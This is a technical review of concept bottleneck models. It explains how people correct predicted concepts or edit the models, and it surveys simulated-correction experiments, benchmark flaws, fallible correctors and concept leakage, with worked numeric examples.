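# Concept interventions on concept bottleneck models as a test of model editing

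## What concept bottlenecks are and what it means to edit one

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a set of concepts people have named in advance, such as "bone spur" in an X-ray or "black wing" in a photograph of a bird, and then predicts a label from those concepts. The model represents each concept as a readable number, so a person can change that number and see how it affects the label, or change how much the concept counts. An ordinary network, or dense network, has no layer built to hold named concepts, so it doesn't give people this access.

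That access makes CBMs a natural test of model editing, which means changing one chosen aspect of a trained model's behavior without retraining it. If edits have unpredictable effects even when a model's parts are named, there is little reason to expect more predictable effects in models whose parts are unnamed.

Around 2009, before concept bottleneck models (CBMs) had that name, researchers were already recognising faces and animals from named attributes. Networks trained directly from pixels to labels later overtook this approach in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks and made the ability to change concepts central to it. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on CBMs, over 80% of which were about images only.

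### The two parts and three ways to train them

Write $x$ for the input, $c$ for the list of $k$ true concept values and $y$ for the true label. The concept predictor $g$ maps the input to predicted concept values, $\hat c = g(x)$. The label predictor $f$ maps those to a predicted label, so the whole model computes

$$\hat y = f(g(x)).$$

Koh and colleagues worked with two tasks. In one, $x$ is a knee X-ray and $y$ is a four-level grade of how severe the patient's osteoarthritis is. The ten concepts are features radiologists use to assign the grade, such as joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification. In the other, $x$ is one of 11,788 bird photographs from the CUB dataset, $y$ is one of 200 species, and the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird attributes were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within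 each species. If most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. The X-rays kept their individual concept labels.

Turning a dense network into a CBM takes little work if the concepts are already labelled. This means resizing one layer to exactly $k$ units and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. The part after that layer is usually small. In the bird model it was a single linear layer, so each species score was a weighted sum of concept values.

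The two parts can learn separately or together. Let $L_Y$ measure the error on the label and $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$. An *independent* bottleneck fits each part on true data, with no contact between them:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\,y^{(i)}\big),\qquad \hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c^{(i)}_j\big).$$

A *sequential* bottleneck fits $\hat g$ in the same way, then freezes it and fits the label predictor on its outputs, mistakes included:

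$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big).$$

A *joint* bottleneck fits both at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c^{(i)}_j\big)\Big].$$

$\lambda$ sets how heavily training weights errors in the concepts relative to errors in the label. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the model becomes a dense network with a layer of $k$ units that need not correspond to concepts, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, it approaches the sequential version.

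The choice of training scheme affects editing because it determines the label predictor's training inputs. In an independent bottleneck, the label predictor learns from true concept values, which are what a person supplies when correcting a mistake. In the other two, it learns from the outputs of $g$, and a corrected value may be unlike any of them. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the resulting trade-off, in which training on predicted probabilities gives better labels but makes it harder to intervene on the concepts.

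### Soft values, missing concepts and routes around the bottleneck

A concept predictor normally produces a probability or a score. Passing that number unchanged to the label predictor gives soft concepts, while thresholding it to 0 or 1 first gives hard concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) makes this distinction. Soft values can carry information about the label or other concepts that the true concept value does not contain. This is called concept leakage.

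Correcting soft values also raises a practical problem. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models passed on raw scores (logits), which have no fixed value that means "present". To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues set its score to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They called this choice ad hoc, and choosing different values would have changed the intervention.

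A concept set is incomplete when the input contains information that helps predict the label but that no concept captures. For example, reptiles are harder to identify from a list of animal attributes that omits "scales". A set is complete when the mutual information $I(Y;X\mid C)$ is close to zero, meaning that the input adds almost nothing about the label beyond what the concepts provide. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that concept sets for real datasets are normally incomplete, since nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need.

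In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) measured how missing concepts affect accuracy, using cartoon robots. They had written the labelling rule themselves, so they knew which concepts were missing. Their concept list covered only the foot shapes that appeared in training, and 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes, which nobody could correct because they were not on the list. With every listed concept corrected to its true value, the CBM labelled 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

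One common remedy is a residual pathway, which passes unnamed information to the label predictor alongside the concepts. The model computes $f(\hat c,\psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ is an unrestricted summary of the input. Koh and colleagues recognized the drawback early. The residual pathway may also encode whether there is a bone spur, in which case changing the bone-spur value doesn't change all the information the model has about bone spurs. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes adding such a pathway as trading interpretability and intervention for accuracy.

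Training a CBM from the start requires concept labels on the training data, which few datasets have. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by fitting the bottleneck to a network that someone has already trained. For each concept they collect images with and without it, possibly from a different dataset, and run them through the network. They then find the direction $v_j$ in its internal representation $h(x)$ that best separates the two groups. The concept's score for a new image is

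$$\hat c_j=\frac{\langle h(x),v_j\rangle}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2},$$

and a new, sparse linear label predictor works from these scores. Such a post-hoc concept bottleneck can also have a residual pathway, which they fit last, with everything else frozen.

Finding $v_j$ is close to training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's internal activations. A probe alone does not permit an edit because, as Koh and colleagues point out, even if a combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it may not be clear how to alter the activations to change only that concept. The post-hoc bottleneck avoids this problem by replacing the end of the network with a label predictor that uses the scores. Edits then apply to this replacement, and the original network's computation from representation to label is no longer used.

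### Changing a prediction and changing the model

Suppose a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" the model has scored is an artefact of the image. The radiologist sets that value to zero and the model recomputes the grade:

$$\hat y' = f(\hat c_1,\dots,\hat c_{j-1},\,v,\,\hat c_{j+1},\dots,\hat c_k),\qquad v=0.$$

This is a concept intervention. It changes one prediction for one patient but leaves $f$ and $g$ unchanged, so the model will make the same mistake if the same artefact appears in the next X-ray.

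The intervention also changes the model's value for a concept, not the knee itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling value can still improve the predicted grade, although reducing the patient's swelling would not improve the arthritis.

A global edit changes the model itself and so affects every later input. The simplest case, and the one Yuksekgonul and colleagues study, is to set a concept's weight for some class to zero. Other edits reach the same place by different means. A practitioner may force a weight to have the sign that domain knowledge suggests. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats a further case, in which the developer wants to remove the influence of some training examples $G$ without retraining, and approximates the new label predictor as

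$$\hat f+H^{-1}\sum_{r\in G}\nabla L_Y\big(\hat f(\hat g(x_r)),\,y_r\big),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. That edit starts from data, whereas setting a weight to zero starts from a judgement about a concept. Only the latter makes any use of the concept's name.

### Three questions to ask of any edit

Testing an edit means checking whether it fixes the error it was meant for, whether the fix carries over to new inputs with the same fault, and what else the edit breaks.

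The questions come from work on dense networks, mainly language models. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, call the corresponding properties reliability, generality and locality. Their example is a model that still names Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson took office. A reliable edit corrects the answer to the original question. A general edit also corrects the answer to a reworded version, "Who is the UK PM?", and a local edit doesn't change the answer to an unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for.

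A concept intervention affects only the input it is applied to, so it cannot spread to other inputs or do damage there. The only open question is whether the label for that input gets better or worse. For a global edit, it is also an open question whether the edit spreads to other inputs and whether it does damage elsewhere, and that damage can be hard to see.

Skirzyński and colleagues show that an edit can pass an ordinary accuracy check and still make a model benefit less from concept corrections. In their example, a robot's type depended partly on whether it had knees, which the concept predictor could detect only at chance level. They required the weight on knees to be non-negative, a constraint a practitioner might well choose. Because the true weight was negative, this set it to zero. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and the constrained model was more accurate than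 the unconstrained one on test robots when nobody corrected any concepts. When someone corrected all of them, the unconstrained model gained about 8 points and the constrained model only 1 or 2, which made the unconstrained model more accurate.

The way edits are scored can also change which editing method ranks best. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) compared four methods for editing facts in a language model. On one dataset, MEMIT ranked first when they tested whether the new answer had become likelier than the old one, but last when they checked the new answer token by token. They also call damage to a model's general abilities a "constant blind spot" of such evaluations.

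### A table without a dog

Yuksekgonul and colleagues set up a test that clearly separates interventions from edits. They trained a classifier on photographs of tables that all included a dog, then tested it on photographs of tables without one. "Dog" is a spurious concept here because it is correlated with the label in the training data but not where the model will be used.

Take invented numbers. The model computes

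$$\text{table score}=2\times\text{dog}+1\times\text{legs}+1\times\text{wood},$$

the rival class "bench" always scores 2.5, and the higher score wins.

| Photograph | Dog | Legs | Wood | Table score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden table, dog beside it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | table (right) |
| Wooden table, no dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | bench (wrong) |
| Metal bench, dog beside it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | table (wrong) |

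For the table without a dog, every concept value is already correct, with legs and wood present and no dog. Replacing these values with the true ones changes nothing, so the score stays at 2. A user could get the label "table" by falsely telling the model that a dog is present, but the model would still label the next table without a dog as a bench.

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, propose a procedure for deciding whether the fault lies in a model's weights or its concepts. The first step is to check whether the concepts include a sound subset that is enough for the right answer. The weights need correcting if such a subset exists, and otherwise the concepts need work. Here legs and wood are sound and are enough to classify these three photographs correctly, so the fault lies in the weights. We would still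 have to choose new weights, since deleting the dog term does not by itself lift a score of 2 above 2.5.

The metal bench example shows that one faulty weight can cause errors in two directions. If an edit made the model recognize tables without dogs but still misclassify benches with dogs as tables, it would fix the reported error but only part of the fault.

### What different studies can show

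Most of the evidence comes from simulated corrections. The experimenter takes test inputs with known concept labels, replaces some of the predicted concept values with the true ones, and measures how much the prediction loss falls, which is called intervenability. This tests how the label predictor responds to correct values, but it cannot reveal a fault like the one in the dog example, where the values were already correct.

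The choice of baseline also matters. In the robot experiments, correcting every concept raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% when it had the concepts of the true rule, and from 77.6% to 85.7% when it had concepts an annotator might have listed. These gains are similar, but a dense network scored 88% on the same task, so only the CBM with the true concepts outperformed it after correction.

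Simulations also usually assume that the corrector is never wrong. When Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, the CBM kept 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, across the true concepts and the annotator's list combined. With a language model of about the same average accuracy, it kept 11%, because most of the language model's errors were on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Research also relies heavily on one dataset. Of the 123 papers Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed, 72 used the CUB birds, whose concept labels are noisy and partly missing.

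Planted shortcuts, such as the dog, do test global edits. The experimenter knows which concept is spurious, removes it, and measures accuracy where the shortcut no longer holds. A good result means that the edit works once somebody has identified the spurious concept. Testing whether people would identify it requires studies in which they see a list of concepts and decide which to remove. Knab and colleagues report that user studies of CBMs are scarce and that much of the evidence on debugging is simulated.

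None of these designs can establish that a model is editable because of its bottleneck. Methods like that of Mitchell and colleagues edit dense networks with no named concepts, so a CBM that improves after an edit might have done no better than a dense network given the same editing effort. Few researchers have made the comparison needed to find out, which is to put the same fault into both kinds of model, try to repair each, and ask the three questions about both repairs.

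## Simulated corrections with ground-truth concept labels

In a simulated correction, a dataset's own concept labels stand in for a human expert. The experimenter usually corrects one concept after another until no predicted values remain, and records the accuracy at each step. Let $\tilde c^{(i)}_t$ hold the true values of the $t$ concepts corrected so far for input $i$, and the predicted values of the rest. The accuracy after $t$ corrections is

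$$A(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(\tilde c^{(i)}_t)=y^{(i)}\big].$$

An intervention curve plots $A(t)$ against $t$. It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and ends at the label predictor's accuracy on fully correct concepts. Its slope shows how much each further question to an expert would improve accuracy.

### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues drew the first of these curves for modern networks, using knee X-rays and bird photographs. The table gives their models' errors before any correction. The error for X-rays is the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance from the true grade on a scale from 0 to 3, and the error for birds is the share of photographs assigned the wrong species.

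| Model | X-ray RMSE | Bird error | Bird error, shifted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Dense network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

Koh and colleagues corrected concepts on the X-rays in the same order for every patient, which they had chosen using held-out data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Because most of the concept labels came from a single radiologist, they took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They added that only careful studies with people could settle this.

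For birds, Koh and colleagues corrected attributes in groups, since a person who looks at a wing reports its colour once rather than answering separate questions about red, black and brown. The 112 attributes form 28 groups. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They picked the groups at random, and many were probably irrelevant to the photograph.

Models with similar accuracy before correction gained different amounts from it. The independent and sequential bird models started within half a point of each other, but the independent one gained more, as one would expect, since its label predictor had learned from true concept values. On the X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that replacing the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer barely changed accuracy on labels and concepts but made corrections less helpful, and they could not explain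 why. They also trained a joint bird model that passed probabilities instead of raw scores to its label predictor. Its error before correction was higher (22.4% against 19.9%), but corrections helped it more. A developer who chose among these models by ordinary accuracy would sometimes pick the one that is harder to correct. In one joint X-ray model, which put too little weight on the concepts in training, corrections slightly raised the error.

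The last column of the table comes from a test without any corrections. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and at test time they shuffled the backgrounds. A dense network can use the background to guess the species. The background is less useful for predicting a concept such as black wings, because many species share it and so it appears against many backgrounds. The bottlenecks made fewer errors than the dense network, but their error still at least doubled, so they relied on the background less but did not ignore it. Koh and colleagues called this a toy experiment and did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

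### Choosing what to correct

An expert's time is the main cost of an intervention, which makes random order wasteful. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing the next concept. The simplest takes the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, where the concept predictor is least certain. A more elaborate rule estimates how far the label prediction would move:

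$$s_j=(1-\hat c_j)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_j=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_j\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_j=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big).$$

Here $\hat y_{\hat c_j=1}$ is the predicted distribution over labels with concept $j$ set to 1, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much it differs from the current prediction. The rule weights each possible answer by its predicted probability. It needs $2k+2$ runs of the label predictor, or 226 for the bird attributes, which is still a small burden compared with a minute of an expert's attention.

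Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 bird attributes to halve the error when they chose attributes at random, but only 12 when they chose by uncertainty. The gap was smaller when one answer settled a whole group of attributes, as it would with a real person. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups at random and 7 by uncertainty. It also helped to let a batch of photographs share one budget of corrections, so that hard photographs got more. On SkinCon, a set of skin images with clinical concepts, the rule that estimates how much a correction would change the predicted label did best, but its lead over random choice was smaller than that of the best rules on birds.

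In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) chose combinations of concepts to correct. They trained a small set of shallow decision trees to imitate the label predictor, using concept values of 0 or 1. For each input, they then asked for the true values of the concepts on the tree paths whose contribution varied most between labels, with at most three concepts per path. Before any correction, replacing the linear label predictor with the trees lowered accuracy by about four points, from 79.8% to 75.9% on the ordinary birds and from 51.8% to 47.9% on the birds with shifted backgrounds. The trees became more accurate than the linear predictor after three rounds of corrections on the ordinary birds and after one on the shifted birds, where seven rounds with the trees matched thirty with the linear predictor.

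Some of that advantage comes from the format of the corrections. The trees take a 0 or 1, whereas the linear model takes a percentile of its training scores, a workaround Koh and colleagues had used. The choice of concepts also matters, because corrections to the same linear model worked better when they followed the trees' choices than when they followed the linear model's own ranking.

Shen and colleagues ran a further test on news articles and restaurant reviews, for which three doctoral students labelled the concepts by hand. In one review, a diner praised the food and service but wished the music had been quieter. The model predicted five stars instead of the true four, giving too much weight to "customer expectations", which the review never mentions. Correcting the concepts that the trees suggested fixed the rating in one round. But the students labelled only texts that the model got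 wrong, so the test could not show whether such corrections would also spoil correct predictions.

### Spreading one correction to related concepts

In a standard CBM, correcting one concept doesn't change the other predicted values. If a person confirms that a bird has a white wing, the model's estimate for a white belly stays the same, although the two often occur together. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attributed much of the effort of making corrections to this. Their baseline needed an average of 13 corrections per photograph to raise accuracy on birds from about 68% to 90%.

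Their remedy is a small network $u$ that reads the partly corrected concept values and re-estimates the ones nobody has checked. It learns from simulated corrections, with the loss

$$\mathcal L(u)=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathrm{CE}\big(u(\tilde c_t),\,c\big),$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy between the re-estimated values and the true ones over a run of $T$ corrections. A rule keeps the network from overwriting anything the person has supplied. The developer can add it to a finished CBM without retraining the rest. In some cases it cut the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy by more than 70%. It also improves the choice of the next question, because concepts that the last answer has already settled no longer look uncertain.

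*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) puts the dependencies into the bottleneck itself. For each input the model predicts a mean score $\mu$ for every concept and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the scores vary together. When a person fixes the scores of a set $S$ of concepts at $\eta_S$, the usual rule for a normal distribution updates the remaining concepts $R$:

$$\mu_R'=\mu_R+\Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(\eta_S-\mu_S).$$

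A person only answers yes or no, so the model still has to turn the answer into a score, which it does using the distribution's confidence region (*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025). *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that the other concepts then respond to this score instead of the answer itself, and that the matrix is too large, with 6,328 distinct entries per photograph for 112 attributes. It proposes a hidden class variable instead. Concepts are independent within each hidden class, but learning that a bird has a black crown makes some classes more likely, which in turn makes a black throat and black underparts more likely.

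All of these methods trade some predictability for efficiency. With a linear label predictor, correcting concept $j$ to $v$ in a standard CBM changes the score of label $y$ by exactly $w_{yj}(v-\hat c_j)$, which anyone can work out beforehand. Once the correction spreads, the change is

$$\Delta s_y=w_{yj}(v-\hat c_j)+\sum_{l\neq j}w_{yl}(\hat c_l'-\hat c_l),$$

and the sum depends on values that a second model has revised and no person has checked. A bird with a black crown and a white throat could lose a correct value this way. The curves average over such cases.

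### Reusing a correction on later inputs

Spreading a correction still doesn't affect the next photograph. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) moves closer to an edit by storing corrections and reusing them. Its system keeps the internal encoding of each input that the CBM got wrong, together with the correction a person made. For each new input, the system finds the nearest stored mistake and applies its correction if the distance is below a threshold. Otherwise, the CBM predicts as usual. Steinmann and colleagues made the threshold as large as they could without lowering overall accuracy on the training data. This gives some protection against damage to other predictions, but only on average.

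The experiments compared the memory with fine-tuning, which means training the CBM further on the same corrected examples. In the digit tasks, the CBM predicts whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, with the digit itself as the concept.

| Test | CBM | CBM with memory | Fine-tuned CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, with few nines in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
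| Digits, with misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The memory always helped. On the inputs where it intervened, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% on birds and from 20.1% to 85.9% on the coloured digits. The bird figure is weak evidence that a correction carries over to new cases, because Steinmann and colleagues stored corrections for the original test photographs and reused them on blurred, darkened or otherwise altered copies of the same photographs. The digits are a better test, because the system applied corrections from one set of images to another. Steinmann and colleagues also tested a CBM trained on handwritten digits on photographs of house numbers. Its accuracy there was 51.0%, no better than chance, and the memory raised it to 57.3%.

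Fine-tuning clearly outperformed the memory on two of the three tasks, including the one with a planted shortcut. The memory's advantages are that adding a correction needs no training and that a person can read the stored corrections and delete a bad one, which is hard to do once fine-tuning has mixed it into the weights. But until someone deletes a wrong correction, the memory applies it to every similar input. Steinmann and colleagues assumed that the feedback was correct and named malicious users as a risk.

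The stored mistakes can also help identify inputs that a person should check. On ordinary bird photographs, this flagged errors about as well as the model's confidence did. It did better than confidence when Steinmann and colleagues trained the model on photographs with a coloured patch that gave away the species, then tested it on photographs without the patch. In that setting, the area under the ROC curve (50% for guessing, 100% for perfect detection) was 85.1% for the memory and 77.4% for confidence. Both methods had a few examples without the patch to learn from.

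### When the correction gives away the label

The bird results have a flaw that affects every method tested on them. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so the "true" value of a concept describes the species rather than the bird in the photograph. There are at most 200 different lists of values, one per species. When Shin and colleagues corrected every attribute, the error fell to 0%, which is only possible if no two species in the test share a list. The full list therefore identifies the species. Even a partial list narrows the options quickly, since eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 cases if each answer halves the remaining candidates.

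Koh and colleagues knew that their bird results were "optimistic" for this reason, and they corrected a value only if the photograph showed that part of the bird. That rule keeps the simulated expert from reporting on a wing that is out of view, but the colour it reports for a visible part may still differ from the colour in the photograph. Shin and colleagues found black terns with white underparts, although most of the species have black ones. The model tended to classify these birds correctly only if the underparts value was black. An expert who looked at the photograph and entered "white" could therefore make a correct prediction wrong, and the experiment would count the false value "black" as the correction.

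The same flaw helps methods that use a correction to one concept to update others. When concept labels are assigned by species, a network can fill in the unchecked attributes by inferring the species and using that species' labels. Its gains on birds may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would handle concepts that vary from case to case.

On the skin images, about 29% of labels were still wrong after Shin and colleagues had corrected every concept, which gives some idea of the difference. Missing concepts probably also contribute to that error. In their artificial data, where they could vary one cause at a time, hiding half of the relevant concepts left an error of about 13% after full correction, compared with zero when none were hidden. Letting concept values vary within a class also raised the final error.

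*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows another way the label can leak into a simulated correction. Its bottleneck is built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. One layer scores concepts in the image, another scores the same concepts for each class name, and the model picks the class whose scores match best. To simulate a correction, the researchers added a fixed amount to the image's score for every concept labelled as present. On birds, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%. The correction fixed 60.67% of the errors and spoiled 9.92% of the correct predictions, or about 827 and 439 photographs respectively. Few other experiments report these two numbers separately, and a curve of average accuracy would have shown only the difference between them.

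Accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the correction. Quadrupling the added amount lowered accuracy to 71.7%, below where it had started. Overwriting all scores with 0 or 1, the closest match to an ordinary concept intervention, lowered it to 58.6%.

Shi and colleagues also ran a control in which they shuffled the labels among the concepts, keeping the number of labels per photograph and the overall frequency of each concept. Accuracy on birds fell to 53.54%, which shows that the model's response depends on which concepts' scores the correction raises. The labels could still have revealed the correct class, though. A language model had listed typical concepts for each class, and an object detector then searched each image only for concepts on the list of its true class, so the correction raised scores only for concepts on that list.

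In a diagnostic test on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, Shi and colleagues removed all concepts outside the true class's list and corrected nothing. Accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, close to the 87.06% reached with simulated corrections. When they kept only the concepts that the detector had found, accuracy fell to 50.7%. The list alone was therefore enough to produce a gain of that size, without any evidence from the image. This effect disappeared in a model trained to treat unsearched concepts as unknown instead of absent. But the main experiments used the model that treats them as absent, so an unknown part of the gain on birds may also come from the list. A stricter control would strengthen concepts that are on the true class's list but not in the picture.

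Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of concepts with written captions in *Caption Bottleneck Models*. A vision-language model describes the image, a filter deletes class names, and a text classifier predicts the label from the description alone. To find each class's concepts, they deleted phrases from training captions and noted which deletions most lowered the true class's score. They then intervened on the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset by adding the true class's top phrase to every caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on flowers, 13.0 on a set of small everyday images and 13.8 on birds (from 41.7% to 55.5%).

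This is closer to giving the classifier the answer than to correcting a mistake. Nobody checked whether the phrase was true of the image, choosing it required knowing the label, and the selection had already favoured phrases that raise that label's score. The gain shows that the classifier responds to an added phrase in the expected direction. Perhaps more tellingly, 44.5% of the birds remained misclassified even with this help.

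### Benchmarks with a known rule

Artificial data can keep the concepts from giving away the label. In the robot task of Skirzyński and colleagues, each robot has its own concept values and the labelling rule sets only the probability of each type, so even a complete and correct list of body parts leaves some doubt about the label. A single well-chosen correction raised the CBM with the true concepts to 91.8%, almost as high as correcting every concept did, because so many of the errors involved the knees. The bird task needed many more corrections, so the number required seems to depend heavily on how a model's errors are distributed.

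The benchmark also lets researchers vary the quality of the concept labels. When CLIP rather than an annotator labelled the training concepts, correcting every concept to its true value lowered the CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Missing concepts were a problem for every design. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three architectures that pass extra image information to the label predictor, and none outperformed the dense network when the concept list lacked some foot shapes. In one of the three, a probe trained on robots with the unlisted feet identified their foot shape from the model's internal values with 99% accuracy, but probes trained on the listed feet were only 30% to 90% accurate. The label predictor was also trained only on the listed feet, so it was in the same position as the less accurate probes.

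Their other task accounts for the work that corrections require. A model has to decide whether a filled-in Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. These concepts determine the label by definition. The model must be right on 99% of the boards it labels and can pass the rest to a person, who checks individual concepts. The work saved is the share of boards the model labels minus the average share of concepts the person has to check, so each check reduces the work saved.

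The CBM labelled 58.8% of blurred boards without help. Checking up to three concepts per deferred board raised the work saved to 66.6%. Checking all 27 let the model label 88.5% of the boards but saved no more work. On sharp boards, three of the four concept-based designs still deferred between 38% and 49% of the boards they had initially deferred, even after a person had verified every concept. The values in the bottleneck then fully determined the answer, but the label predictors still had low confidence on boards with only a few violations, a problem that concept interventions cannot fix.

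### A corrector who makes mistakes

Simulated corrections usually assume that the corrector is never wrong. This assumption matters more when the concept predictor is more accurate. Koh and colleagues' bird models got about 3.4% of attributes wrong, or roughly 4 out of 112. A birdwatcher who judged all 112 with 95% accuracy would get between 5 and 6 wrong, so using their labels instead would increase the number of errors.

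The robots show the same effect. With the true concepts and a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time, one correction raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%. Allowing three lowered it to 86.6%, and correcting every concept lowered it to 86.0%. With an expert who was always right, accuracy rose to 91.8% and stayed there. Choosing concepts well therefore saves a fallible expert time and also limits the errors they introduce, because they correct only the values the model is most likely to have wrong.

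Skirzyński and colleagues also confirmed that errors on knees explain why the language model helped less than the equally accurate simulated expert. When they swapped only the two correctors' answers on knees, the gains switched too.

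## Theory and measurement of concept leakage

Concept leakage makes it risky to correct soft values. Replacing a value with the true one removes an error, but it also deletes any other information the label predictor got from the exact number.

### How one number can carry two facts

A hypothetical model has a single concept, which is present in every input. A hidden factor $u$ is 0 in half of the inputs and 1 in the other half, and the label equals $u$. The factor is not a named concept, but the concept predictor outputs 0.9 when $u$ is 1 and 0.7 when $u$ is 0. The label predictor outputs 1 if the concept predictor's output is above 0.8 and 0 otherwise.

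| Hidden factor and label | Soft value | Label predicted from it | Label after correcting the concept to 1 | Label predicted from the hard value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 (right) | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |

The model starts with 100% accuracy. Setting the concept to its true value of 1 erases the difference between the two kinds of input, and accuracy falls to 50%. With hard concepts, both 0.9 and 0.7 become 1 before they reach the label predictor, so accuracy would be 50% from the start.

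The concept predictor's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because both values count as "present" and so the predictor is always right. A global edit would be just as misleading, because setting the concept's weight to zero would lower task accuracy by 50 points. A developer might conclude that the concept matters for the task, although it is the same in every input.

Joint training can encourage this behaviour. With the usual logarithmic loss, outputting 0.9 and 0.7 instead of 1 raises the concept loss by about 0.23, the average of $-\ln 0.9$ and $-\ln 0.7$. But it can reduce the label loss from $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, the loss from guessing, to almost zero. Leaking therefore lowers the joint loss whenever $\lambda$, the weight on concept errors, is below about 3. If the model outputs 0.99 and 0.97 instead, the concept loss is only 0.02, and leaking lowers the joint loss for $\lambda$ up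 to about 34, provided the label predictor can respond to such a small difference.

Havasi and colleagues illustrate leakage with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and tails, so these two concepts should not distinguish them. But a concept predictor that recognizes the animal can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for a cat and do the reverse for a dog. The label predictor can then distinguish cats from dogs by comparing the two scores.

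### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Mutual information, $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$ and $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two kinds of leakage.

Task leakage means that the representation contains more information about the label than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y).$$

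In the example above, the true concept never varies, so $I(C;Y)=0$. The soft value reveals the label completely, so $I(\hat C;Y)=1$ bit.

Inter-concept leakage means that the representation of one concept contains more information about another concept than the true value does:

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j).$$

Concepts can legitimately share some information. Black wings and black bellies often occur together, so a correct value for one should help to predict the other. There is leakage if the wing value is 0.95 on birds with black bellies and 0.85 on birds with equally black wings but bellies of another color. Correcting the wing value to 1 would then remove evidence about the belly.

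### The first diagnostic experiments

The early experiments tested whether models given concepts that could not explain the label could still predict it. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottlenecks on the knee X-rays with only one concept at a time. For comparison, they also predicted the arthritis grade from that concept's true value.

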